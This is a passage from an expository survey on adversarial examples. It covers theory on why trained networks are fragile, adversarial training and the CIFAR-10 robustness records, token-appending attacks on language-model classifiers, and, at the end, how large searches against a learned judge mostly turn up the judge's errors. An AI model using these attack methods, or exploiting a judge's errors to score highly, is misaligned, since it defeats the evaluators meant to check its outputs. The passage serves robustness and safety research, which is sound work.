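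The argument combines three bounds. The output is at most a in size, the gradient at the input is at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that far against the gradient therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a. The hard part is bounding how much a random convolution can stretch its input, because the repeated weights make the entries of its matrix dependent on one another. A Fourier decomposition splits the matrix into small blocks that act separately, and standard results on random matrices apply to each one.

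These theorems describe networks only at the start of training. Daniely and Schacham also attacked trained networks, with two to eight layers, that classified MNIST digits as even or odd. They scaled each image vector to a length of 28, and gradient descent changed the classification of most of the 1,000 images they tried within a distance of a few units. These distances fit the theory, but they don't show that the fragility is left over from the random start. The theorems do imply that nearly all settings of the weights give a fragile network in the architectures they cover, so if such a network is robust, training must have made it robust.

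### Weights that gradient descent never changes

Training can fail to do this for a reason that is easy to derive for a linear classifier. Let the score be w·x, the label y be +1 or −1, and the loss be ℓ(y w·x). By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is ℓ′(y w·x) y x. The first two factors are single numbers, so each update moves w by a multiple of the training input:

w ← w − ηℓ′(y w·x) y x

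After any number of steps, the weights are the starting weights w₀ plus a combination of training inputs:

w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, all the products u·xᵢ are zero, so the weight along u never changes and u·w = u·w₀. This also holds for training in batches or with momentum, which only adds such updates together.

Suppose an input has 1,000 coordinates, but the data vary in only 10 of them and are zero in the rest. Training leaves the weights on the other 990 coordinates at their random initial values, which have a standard deviation of 0.1. As a vector, these weights have a length of 0.1 × √990, or about 3.15. They contribute nothing to the score of any training or test input, but shifting an input with a score of 1 by 1/3.15, or about 0.32, in the direction opposite to them flips its classification. This shift moves each of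 the 990 coordinates by about 0.01.

The earlier rule, "sign of a + 10b", could arise this way. If b is always zero in the data, gradient descent doesn't change b's weight, so a weight that starts at 10 stays at 10.

Two simple remedies are to start with smaller weights and to use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Fitting the data keeps restoring the 10 useful weights, while the other 990 shrink towards zero. The table uses a factor of 0.999.

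| Starting deviation | Weight decay | Length of the 990 weights | Perpendicular shift that flips a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 3.15 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 steps | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 steps | 0.021 | 47 |
| 0.001 | None | 0.031 | 32 |
| 0 | None | 0 | No shift is enough |

The last row matters for Yudkowsky's claim. A linear classifier that starts from zero ends up as a combination of training inputs, so it ignores every direction perpendicular to all of them. The error in the first row came from the random starting weights, and gradient descent did not remove it.

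Photographs, by contrast, vary at least a little in almost every direction, so training does change the weights, but it can do so extremely slowly. If the loss is the squared error and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the gap between a weight and its best value by 1 − ηv, where v is the variance of the data along the corresponding principal direction. With η = 0.1, the gap halves in about 7 steps when v is 1, and in about 69,000 steps when v is 0.0001.

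### The same argument with a hidden layer

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They trained only the first layer and kept the output weights fixed. The derivative of the loss with respect to a unit's weights is again a multiple of x if the unit is active, and zero if it is inactive. If the data lie in a linear subspace, training therefore doesn't change the part of each unit's weights perpendicular to that subspace.

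They then bounded the slope of the trained network in the perpendicular directions. If ℓ of the d dimensions are perpendicular to the data and k of the m units are active at an input, the slope there is almost certainly at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

and at most twice that. With 990 of 1,000 dimensions perpendicular and half the units active, it lies between 0.5 and 1.0. If the slope stayed constant, a shift of between 1 and 2 would flip a score of 1, while the inputs Melamed and colleagues have in mind would be about √1000, or 31.6, long.

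A steep slope does not guarantee a flip, since units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which gives a single direction that flips every input in the subspace, though inputs must move different distances along it. This theorem needs far more perpendicular dimensions than hidden units. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, its condition allows only four units. If one of them is active and opposes the current label, the shift that guarantees a flip for an input with a score of 1 has length about 45, which is longer than the input. The theorem therefore describes how the distance scales in very high dimensions but is of little use for a network of this size. They regard the condition on width as a limitation of their proof.

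In experiments that went beyond the theorem, they trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits reduced to their 32 main directions of variation. When they made the first layer's starting weights smaller, perpendicular and unrestricted attacks both needed larger changes to the input, while attacks confined to the data's subspace were hardly affected. Smaller starting weights therefore remove one source of errors but leave any errors among natural inputs unchanged, which fits the distinction that Stutz and colleagues drew between errors on and off the manifold.

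It is unclear how much of the fragility of real image classifiers this mechanism explains. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal directions account for 95 per cent of the variance, so the data are close to a low-dimensional subspace but not inside one. The manifold of photographs is also curved, and a curved set can extend into every dimension. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, but its points span a plane and leave no direction in it untrained. Melamed and colleagues state the curved case as an open problem. Developers also routinely train image classifiers with weight decay, which should have removed much more of the fragility than it has if leftover starting weights were the main cause.

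### Fragile solutions from any starting point

Gradient descent can also end at a fragile network for reasons unrelated to its starting weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and a training method tends to arrive at a particular kind. Researchers call this tendency the method's implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies the implicit bias of gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

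Once a network labels every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the logistic loss by scaling up its weights, so the weights grow without limit while their direction settles. Earlier work had shown where it settles for ReLU networks like these. Let θ stand for all the weights and N(x) for the network's output. The final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution to this problem:

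minimise |θ|² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Roughly, training moves toward the smallest weights that give each example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Small weights put the boundary far from the data in a linear classifier, but not necessarily in a network with a hidden layer, as an example from Vardi and colleagues shows.

In a simple example, 1,000 training inputs in 1,000 dimensions each lie on their own axis, at a distance of √1000, or 31.6, from the origin. Half are labelled +1 and half −1. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per example, give every example a score equal to its label. In the first network, each unit has a bias (a constant added to its input) of −1, which keeps it off unless the input is close to its own example. Changing the predicted label takes a shift of 15.8. The second network has no biases, and its first-layer weights are half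 as large. Its squared weights sum to about 1 per unit instead of 2, so it is the better solution by the criterion above. However, every example now sits exactly at the point where all the other units begin to switch on. Moving a positive example slightly towards all 500 negative ones activates 500 opposing units at once. Each contributes very little, but together they change the predicted label after a total shift of just over 1.41.

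Their theorem covers training sets of m nearly perpendicular inputs of length √d. If both labels are reasonably common, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width, changes its label on every training example after a shift of order √(d/m). For networks with at least m hidden units, there also exists a robust one whose labels change only after a shift of order √d. The harmful direction is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Because it depends only on the data, the same shift works, up to its sign, on all the examples and on every network trained on them. This is one rigorous account of why separately trained networks share adversarial examples, but it doesn't cover the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw between networks trained on different halves of the data.

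The theorem covers only training examples, and only when there are fewer of them than dimensions. In simulations with d^1.5 examples in d dimensions, for d up to 1,000, a single small shift still flipped the classification of all the examples with the lowest scores, which made up at least 92 per cent of the training set. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But Vardi and colleagues trained these networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than anyone goes in practice, and raised the step size during training.

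Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both weaknesses by assuming that the data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, each cluster having one label. The training set can then be much larger than the number of dimensions, d, and the result applies to new inputs. They proved that gradient flow, once the training loss is low enough, moves towards a network that labels almost all new inputs correctly, even if it has far more weights than examples. But a shift of order √(d/k) changes this network's label for nearly every new input, while a robust network with one unit per cluster tolerates shifts of order √d. With 100 clusters, ignoring constants, the robust network tolerates shifts ten times as large.

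A linear rule shows why. Its weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, divided by d. The rule gives every centre a score of magnitude 1 with the correct sign, but the weight vector combines the directions of all k clusters and has length √(k/d), so an attacker can push along all of them at once. In the robust network, only the unit for the nearest cluster is active, so a small push towards the others has no effect. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained ReLU network, although it is not linear, is sensitive to all k directions in the same way as the linear rule.

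Unlike the errors due to leftover weights, these errors involve a harmful direction in which the data vary. The altered inputs are still off-distribution. When the noise within a cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the shift is of order √(d/k) standard deviations, which is large under the theorem's assumptions. So if a good density model is used to judge typicality, these errors fit Yudkowsky's wording no better than ordinary adversarial examples do.

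### The same training with a different activation

In these results, a robust network exists but gradient descent does not find it. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that this outcome also depends on the activation function. They kept the clustered data and the training method but replaced the ReLU with a version raised to a power p and rescaled by the length of the unit's weights. This unit responds much less than an ordinary ReLU to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

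The change affects the early part of training, when the weights are still tiny and mostly change direction rather than size. Each input that activates a unit pulls the unit's weights towards itself or pushes them away, depending on its label, with a strength proportional to cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the weights. For p = 1, the ordinary ReLU, all these inputs pull equally, and the unit turns towards the average of its class. For p = 3, the nearer cluster has more influence. If the cosines with two clusters are 0.6 and 0.3, the nearer one pulls four times as hard, and the unit tends to settle on it.

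With cluster centres of length 1, a shift of about 1/√K flips the output of a classifier built from class averages, where K is the number of clusters. That is about 0.32 for ten clusters, while a classifier built from individual centres withstands shifts of up to about 0.71 for any K. Min and Vidal proved these bounds for classifiers they wrote down explicitly. They conjectured that training reaches those classifiers, and supported this with a partial proof on simplified data and a simulation in 1,000 dimensions. In the simulation, a network with p = 1 learned the two class averages, and one with p = 3 learned all ten centres and was much more robust.

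The partial proof is also incomplete for ordinary ReLU networks. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, in a related setting, gradient descent drives each hidden unit's weights to a weighted average of the useful features, even though a perfectly robust network exists.

Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. The networks with higher p withstood L-infinity attacks better and were slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. But their units did not learn the individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain.

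### Which ingredient to blame

Changing one factor at a time shows that none of the three causes acts alone. Ilyas and colleagues made CIFAR-10 networks partly robust by changing only the training images. Min and Vidal got a more robust network by changing only the activation function. In a linear model with fixed data, starting the weights at zero removes the errors in unused directions without any change to gradient descent.

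Still, some errors come mainly from one source. Fragility before training comes from the architecture and the random initial weights. Errors in directions in which the data never vary also come from those weights, and plain gradient descent contributes only by not removing them. The averaging of clusters is the strongest evidence that the optimiser causes errors, because it occurs from any starting point and at any width, but it also requires ReLU units and data with many clusters per class. Errors that rely on a faint but predictive pattern come from the data, and any method that rewards accuracy alone would tend to produce them.

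The theorems show that common networks trained in the common way can be fragile even when an equally large robust network fits the same data. They do not show that whatever gradient descent learns will have squiggles. Applying them to real classifiers takes some extrapolation. The results on trained networks cover only one hidden layer, and the work on implicit bias also assumes that training continues indefinitely. The assumptions of Frei and colleagues are also demanding. At the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, with exactly perpendicular cluster centres, they allow about 300 clusters if there is almost no noise, but only nine if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.018 in each direction. The total length of that noise is about 1, compared with about 55 for the centres. With a noise deviation of 1 in each direction, even two clusters need more than a million dimensions. The simulations suggest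 that the effects appear well outside these limits, but they also used small networks and mostly artificial data.

The loss also matters, and it may be the easiest ingredient to change. If an attacker can shift each input by up to ε, the worst-case score of a linear classifier is y w·x − ε|w|. The second term contains every weight, including those in directions where the data have no component, so gradient descent on a loss based on this score shrinks them. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a loss of this form for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. Under its assumptions, gradient flow on the last layer approaches the best achievable robust classifier as the amount of data grows. At least in a model this simple, the optimiser that misses robust networks under the ordinary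 loss can therefore find one under the worst-case loss.

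## Up to 2026: whether adversarial training removes the errors and matches human sight

In simple models, gradient descent finds a robust classifier once the loss accounts for the attacker's best move. Researchers have trained deep networks this way for years, and the method, called adversarial training, has become the most widely studied defence. Christiano had this method in mind in 2018 when he guessed that a big enough network with enough data would become robust.

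### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on pictures as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the average loss on the worst picture within the attacker's reach:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The attacker chooses any change δ within the perturbation budget to maximize the loss, which is the inner maximum. The trainer chooses the network's weights to minimize that maximum. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every picture, no allowed change could fool the network.

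Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the team approximated it with projected gradient descent, which despite its name climbs the loss. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, the procedure was:

1. Start from a random picture within 8/255 of the original in every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
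3. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been seven moves, then update the weights using the altered picture and the original label.

In symbols, each move is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π the projection. For example, a colour value of 100 out of 255 may range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and its slope stays positive, it moves to 105 and 107, and then to 109, which the projection lowers to 108.

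Updating the weights on the altered picture is correct if the loss is smooth and the picture maximizes it. Under these conditions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at that picture. ReLU networks are not smooth and the search finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

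To see how much the search was missing, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test pictures. The runs ended in widely separated places, but their final losses were almost the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Isolated errors that gradients do not lead to could still exist. When the researchers instead trained a network with the one-step sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues at the full budget, it learned to resist that attack but had no robustness against the longer search.

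The formula keeps the original label y for every picture within the budget, which assumes that no allowed change can turn a cat into something else. This is usually true at 8/255. The assumption is less safe for the MNIST digits, where the budget was 0.3, because Tramèr and colleagues could often make people see a different digit with changes of up to 0.4. Where the assumption fails, adversarial training teaches the network a wrong answer.

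### Why it takes a larger network

A robust boundary has to avoid a whole box of pictures around each training example, which can require a much more complicated shape than separating the examples themselves. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small convolutional network. The smallest version could learn to read ordinary digits, but under adversarial training it gave every digit the same label. As the network grew, its worst-case loss fell steadily. When Christiano later guessed that robust labelling takes more capacity than ordinary labelling, this experiment already supported him.

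On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network ten times as wide as a standard one labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8 per cent.

Images altered to fool an ordinarily trained copy of the network lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 87.3 to about 86 per cent. Images altered to fool a second adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2 per cent. Adversarial training had therefore removed nearly all the errors that attacks on an ordinary network expose, but the two adversarially trained networks still had many errors in common.

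The protection also depended on the largest change allowed in training. The MNIST network, trained on changes of up to 0.3, resisted changes up to that size, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they were slightly larger.

### The record on CIFAR-10

Most other defences failed when someone retested them, as PixelDefend and the ten detectors had. Even defences that their makers had tested with attacks designed to break them often failed against new attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, began in response. Its organisers count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and think it is still unclear which approaches actually work. They test every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the network's gradients and some only its outputs. They also accept results from attacks tailored to a particular network, and they report the lowest known accuracy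 for each network.

The leading networks since 2017 have all used adversarial training, combined with more data, greater size or small design changes. Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled images in 2019, and their network scores 59.53 per cent on RobustBench. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained on tens of millions of synthetic images, and Peng and colleagues improved the layout of the network. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the current record by modifying that network without retraining it.

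| Year | Network | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues (20-step attack) | 45.8% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 75.28% |

The first figure would be slightly lower under AutoAttack, the stronger test. In July 2026 the last entry still led the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 robust networks from that leaderboard, and none was from after 2024. This may be as much because researchers became more interested in language models as because of a technical limit.

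The record network labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly. For about one in five of those, it mislabels some altered version within 8/255 of the original. The share was nearly half for the 2017 network and is practically all for an ordinary network.

Amini and colleagues gained their 1.6 points by removing small fluctuations inside the network. For each channel (one kind of internal measurement), they computed the mean and standard deviation over the training set. The modified network replaces any value within a set number of standard deviations of the mean with the mean itself, and leaves other values unchanged. They reasoned that values near the mean carry little information about the label but that an attacker can exploit them. The replacement has a slope of zero, which can hide errors from attacks that follow gradients. AutoAttack's gradient-free part partly guards against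 this problem, but a tailored attack could plausibly erase a gain this small.

Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the 98 networks averaged 87.5 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5 per cent. Part of this gap arises because some of the robust networks use older or smaller designs. When he compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, the average gap was 7.6 points. The record network trails the best ordinary classifier by 5.9 points. Yudkowsky's prediction was about *competitive* methods, so a loss of this size supports it, although the most robust networks lose less accuracy than the average robust network.

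### A ceiling below 100 per cent

No network can be expected to score 100 per cent on this test, because the attacks sometimes change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the ceiling from the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and averaged about 64 per cent correct. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent.

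The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because too few labellers could recognise the original class with enough confidence. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse had come to look like another animal. The others showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and estimated human accuracy to 96.46 per cent.

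This ceiling is a rough estimate. It rests on three people who knew the purpose of the study, and they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same 2,629 images before the attack. The pictures are tiny, and some are hard to read even when unaltered. So about 3 of the 9.5 points between the human estimate and 100 per cent are unrelated to the attack. The estimate also does not measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them, since this one targeted the network.

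Even with a ceiling of 90 per cent, the record is about 15 points too low. The inputs that make up this gap are adversarial examples in the full sense, because people would not get them wrong.

### How far more data and larger networks go

The same team asked how much of the remaining gap they could close by training on a larger scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the resulting losses. For perfect synthetic images, one formula is

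loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last one, E, stays however large they become, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent.

The formulas were useful for allocating computing power. They implied that the previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights beat it by about one point using the same amount of training computation. But the formulas imply that reaching human accuracy by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. The study's best network had used a little over 10²¹ operations.

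If the fit holds, a large enough network with enough data would be about as robust as people on this test, much as Christiano guessed. But it would need up to a billion times the computation of the 2024 record, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's prediction. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and this one assumes that methods don't improve, though Amini and colleagues gained more than a point from a change that needed almost no computation.

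Scaling up ordinary training helps with other kinds of altered pictures, but slowly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks visibly changed the pictures, for example by adding coloured geometric masks, applying blur and other corruptions, or rendering them in artistic styles. An attack succeeded if the model had labelled the original image correctly and mislabelled the altered one. The average success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. On the fitted line, the success rate falls from about 36 per cent for the smallest dataset to about 23 per cent for the largest.

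These slopes do not separate the effect of more data from that of larger models, because models with more data also tended to be larger. The choice of data mattered too. The best model, from the DINOv2 family, had a success rate of 10.3 per cent, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to that rate but did not match it. Six people who labelled masked pictures were more than 93 per cent accurate at every mask strength.

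Christiano's guess was about networks trained on altered inputs, so a better test of it is the work of Zimmerli and colleagues, who trained three networks on masked pictures. The networks coped with masks of new shapes but not new colours. As with the MNIST budget, training on one kind of change gave only limited protection against others.

### Language-model classifiers

Adversarial training also works on text, where the range of model sizes is much wider. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam emails or telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Their main attack adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text. It uses the gradient to list promising replacements for single tokens, keeps the best one and repeats.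 A spam email with ten odd tokens at the end is still spam, so the intended label does not change. For tasks where the construction did not guarantee this, the team confirmed it by hand on a sample.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the one with 12 billion weights. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

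In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. This is a small version of the retraining that Christiano had proposed. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually held steady or improved. The method's average performance matched what Christiano had expected.

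Larger models needed fewer rounds and fewer altered texts to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation because each round uses more in a larger model.

Attackers can also use more computation. For the spam task, Howe and colleagues estimated how much an attacker needs to succeed 2 per cent of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would succeed more often than before. The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models, and the team suggested that the defender could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, though none of the models they tested had reached that point.

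Two further experiments help show what kind of errors remain. In the first, a second attack chose tokens that were highly probable under a small language model. A sample of the resulting texts passed a simple density test, a filter that rejects improbable text. Models of every size that had been trained against the first attack also resisted this one. They resisted less well when the attacker moved the added tokens away from the end of the text. With the tokens nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost more of it. No model reliably resisted when the tokens came at the beginning, and the adversary in Yudkowsky's prediction would not be limited to adding tokens at the end.

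Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public data from these experiments and asked how the defender's bill grows with the size of the model. He took eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, and measured the computation needed to bring the success rate on spam down to 10 per cent, including the cost of finding the altered texts. If N is the number of weights, the computation grew as

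N^0.60

with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computation to defend. The original training of these models grows in proportion to N, so the defence became relatively cheaper, falling from about 0.3 per cent of the original training at the smallest size to 0.03 per cent at the largest. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

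This fits Christiano's hope that the extra work of making a system safe stays small as AI improves, but it is a limited test. Canale held the attack at 128 rounds of replacement for every model size, so the result does not contradict the finding that attackers gain faster when both sides increase their effort. The training procedure also changed with size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, which may have made small models seem to need too much training and the exponent too low. The four sizes that shared one procedure were too few to settle this, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. When the models trained on random added tokens instead of carefully chosen ones, none reached the target with any amount of training measured.

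A target of 10 per cent may be enough for Christiano's argument from average performance, but a model that fails against one attack in ten, or even one in twenty, still has errors of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. Up to 2026, no published network refutes that prediction, even for changes as small as 8/255.

### Small changes that alter what people see

A network with high robust accuracy may still draw its boundaries in different places from people. Some evidence suggests that adversarial training brings the two closer. People made the same mistakes as the network of Bartoldson and colleagues on some altered images, and searches that start from static produce recognisable animals more often when the network is robust.

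In 2023 Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this with photographs from ImageNet. They used a robust network to compute changes with an L2 length of up to 30, and asked people what the altered pictures showed. By the same measure, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The changes often altered people's answers, while random changes of the same size did not. Bartoldson and colleagues note that people are more easily misled when the attacked network is robust. Pictures made with ordinary networks had fooled people only when they had very little time to look, but extra time may not help with changes from robust networks.

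These changes are small compared with the distance between photographs but large compared with the usual budgets. ImageNet pictures of the common size have 150,528 colour values, so a change of length 30, spread evenly, moves each value by about 20 of the 255 steps. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 lets each value move by at most 4 steps, which limits the length to about 6.

The result undermines the assumption, made when adversarial training keeps labels fixed, that people judge images the same way throughout a wide region around every photograph. A robust network that changes its label in that region may therefore be agreeing with people. The result does not show that people have errors as close to each picture as networks do. Nobody can follow gradients through a person's visual system, so researchers have to compute changes on a network and test whether they also affect people. Individual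 people might have weaknesses of their own that this method would miss.

### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Image changes that carry over from robust networks to people show that the two share some sensitivities, but they could still sort pictures into categories very differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They made pictures that two robust networks label differently and asked people which network was right.

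They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers of different designs and BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The generator takes 128 random numbers and a list of weights for the thousand ImageNet classes. For each pair of networks and each pair of classes, such as lion and container ship, an evolutionary search adjusted the random numbers and the balance between the two classes. It looked for a picture to which the first network assigned a high probability of "lion" and the second a high probability of "container ship". The search used only the networks' outputs, so it did not need gradients.

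The experiment used 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes drawn from a set of eight. Sixty participants each judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two classes, so every picture received ten judgements.

| Predictor of a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four robust networks, on pictures made to target them | 48.6 to 51.3% |
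| Majority of the other participants, on the same pictures | 85.0 to 86.8% |
| The four networks, on pictures made for the other three | 64.6 to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on all the pictures (average) | 67.3% |
| Another single participant, on all the pictures (average) | 81.3% |

The figures are near 50 per cent largely because of the experiment's design. On each picture the two targeted networks give opposite answers, so a participant who has to choose between those answers agrees with exactly one network. Each pair of networks must therefore average 50 per cent, as must all four together, however good they are.

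The design allows people to agree with some networks more often than others. If one of the four had labelled pictures as people do, people would have sided with it consistently. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, such a network agreed with people's choices 85.5 to 87.9 per cent of the time, even on pictures made to target it. In the actual experiment, people sided with each of the four networks almost equally often, even on pictures where all ten participants agreed. So none of the four was close to human judgement or clearly closer to it than the others.

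The 17 further networks measure the general gap better, because nobody used them to make or choose the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the networks' margin above chance was a little over half that of the participants. The networks agreed with each other 67.2 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. The researchers had selected these pictures because robust networks disagree about them, and agreement on ordinary photographs would be much higher.

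Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between the 17 networks' robustness and their agreement with people, which is a reason to doubt that a higher RobustBench score would by itself close the gap. But the study included no ordinarily trained networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training had already helped. Earlier work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte suggests that it does help. In 2020 they made similar pictures for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and when a robust network disagreed with an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the robust one.

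The gap probably exists because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within small regions around the training pictures. People judge the generated pictures consistently, but these pictures lie far outside those regions, where the training objective does not constrain the network's decision boundary.

These pictures come closer to Yudkowsky's description than the fooling images of 2014 did. All of them contain something that looks like an object, and people usually agree on what it is. The researchers also kept the length of the generator's input, a vector of 128 random numbers, close to its length in training. But the search always blended two classes, while each ImageNet photograph has a single label, and Reznik and colleagues say that the results do not necessarily look natural. A picture that blends a lion with a container ship is not typical of ImageNet. The study therefore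 shows that robust networks mislabel images that people can readily classify, but not that those images would pass for training data. To show that, a search would have to keep to one class at a time and discard every picture that people or a good density model could tell from a photograph.

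## Up to 2026: what happens when a search runs against a learned judge

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by looking for them. In 2018 Yudkowsky worried about systems that would run into such errors by themselves, because they search for outputs that score highly. Such a system may rely on a learned judge, a trained model whose score helps to choose among actions, plans or outputs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that even if the judge is right about nearly every plan that people would naturally show it, letting it "drive an enormous search" for highly optimised plans can be unsafe, because it might behave very differently on those plans.

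### A search of a billion plans

Suppose a system generates plans at random and keeps those that its judge gives the top score. One plan in a hundred million is excellent, and the judge gives all of these the top score. It also mistakenly gives the top score to one bad plan in a million. A test on 10,000 random plans would have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing such a mistake.

| Plans considered | False winners expected | True winners expected | Chance of finding any winner |
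|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.01 | 64% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10 | Practically 100% |

In the largest search, 99 per cent of the winners are mistakes. There are a hundred false winners for each true one whatever the size of the search, but a small search seldom finds either kind. It usually returns an ordinary decent plan, which the judge scores correctly. The same judge can therefore work well for years in a system that compares a few thousand plans and fail in one that compares a billion.

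To make half of the winners genuine, the developers would have to cut the judge's error rate a hundredfold, to one in a hundred million. To confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the judge would have to assess about 300 million randomly chosen plans without a mistake. A second judge could help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If it wrongly passed one bad plan in a thousand, about one false winner would remain beside the ten true ones. But if it shared half of the first judge's errors, about 500 false winners would remain. The transfer of ordinary attacks in Nakkiran's experiment showed that this much overlap is realistic for image classifiers.

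The result also depends on where the plans come from. If a skilled planner produced an excellent plan once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge's mistakes stayed at one in a million, a search of a million plans would find 100 excellent plans and one that the judge had wrongly rated excellent. But a search that follows the judge's gradient can find errors far more often than random sampling would.

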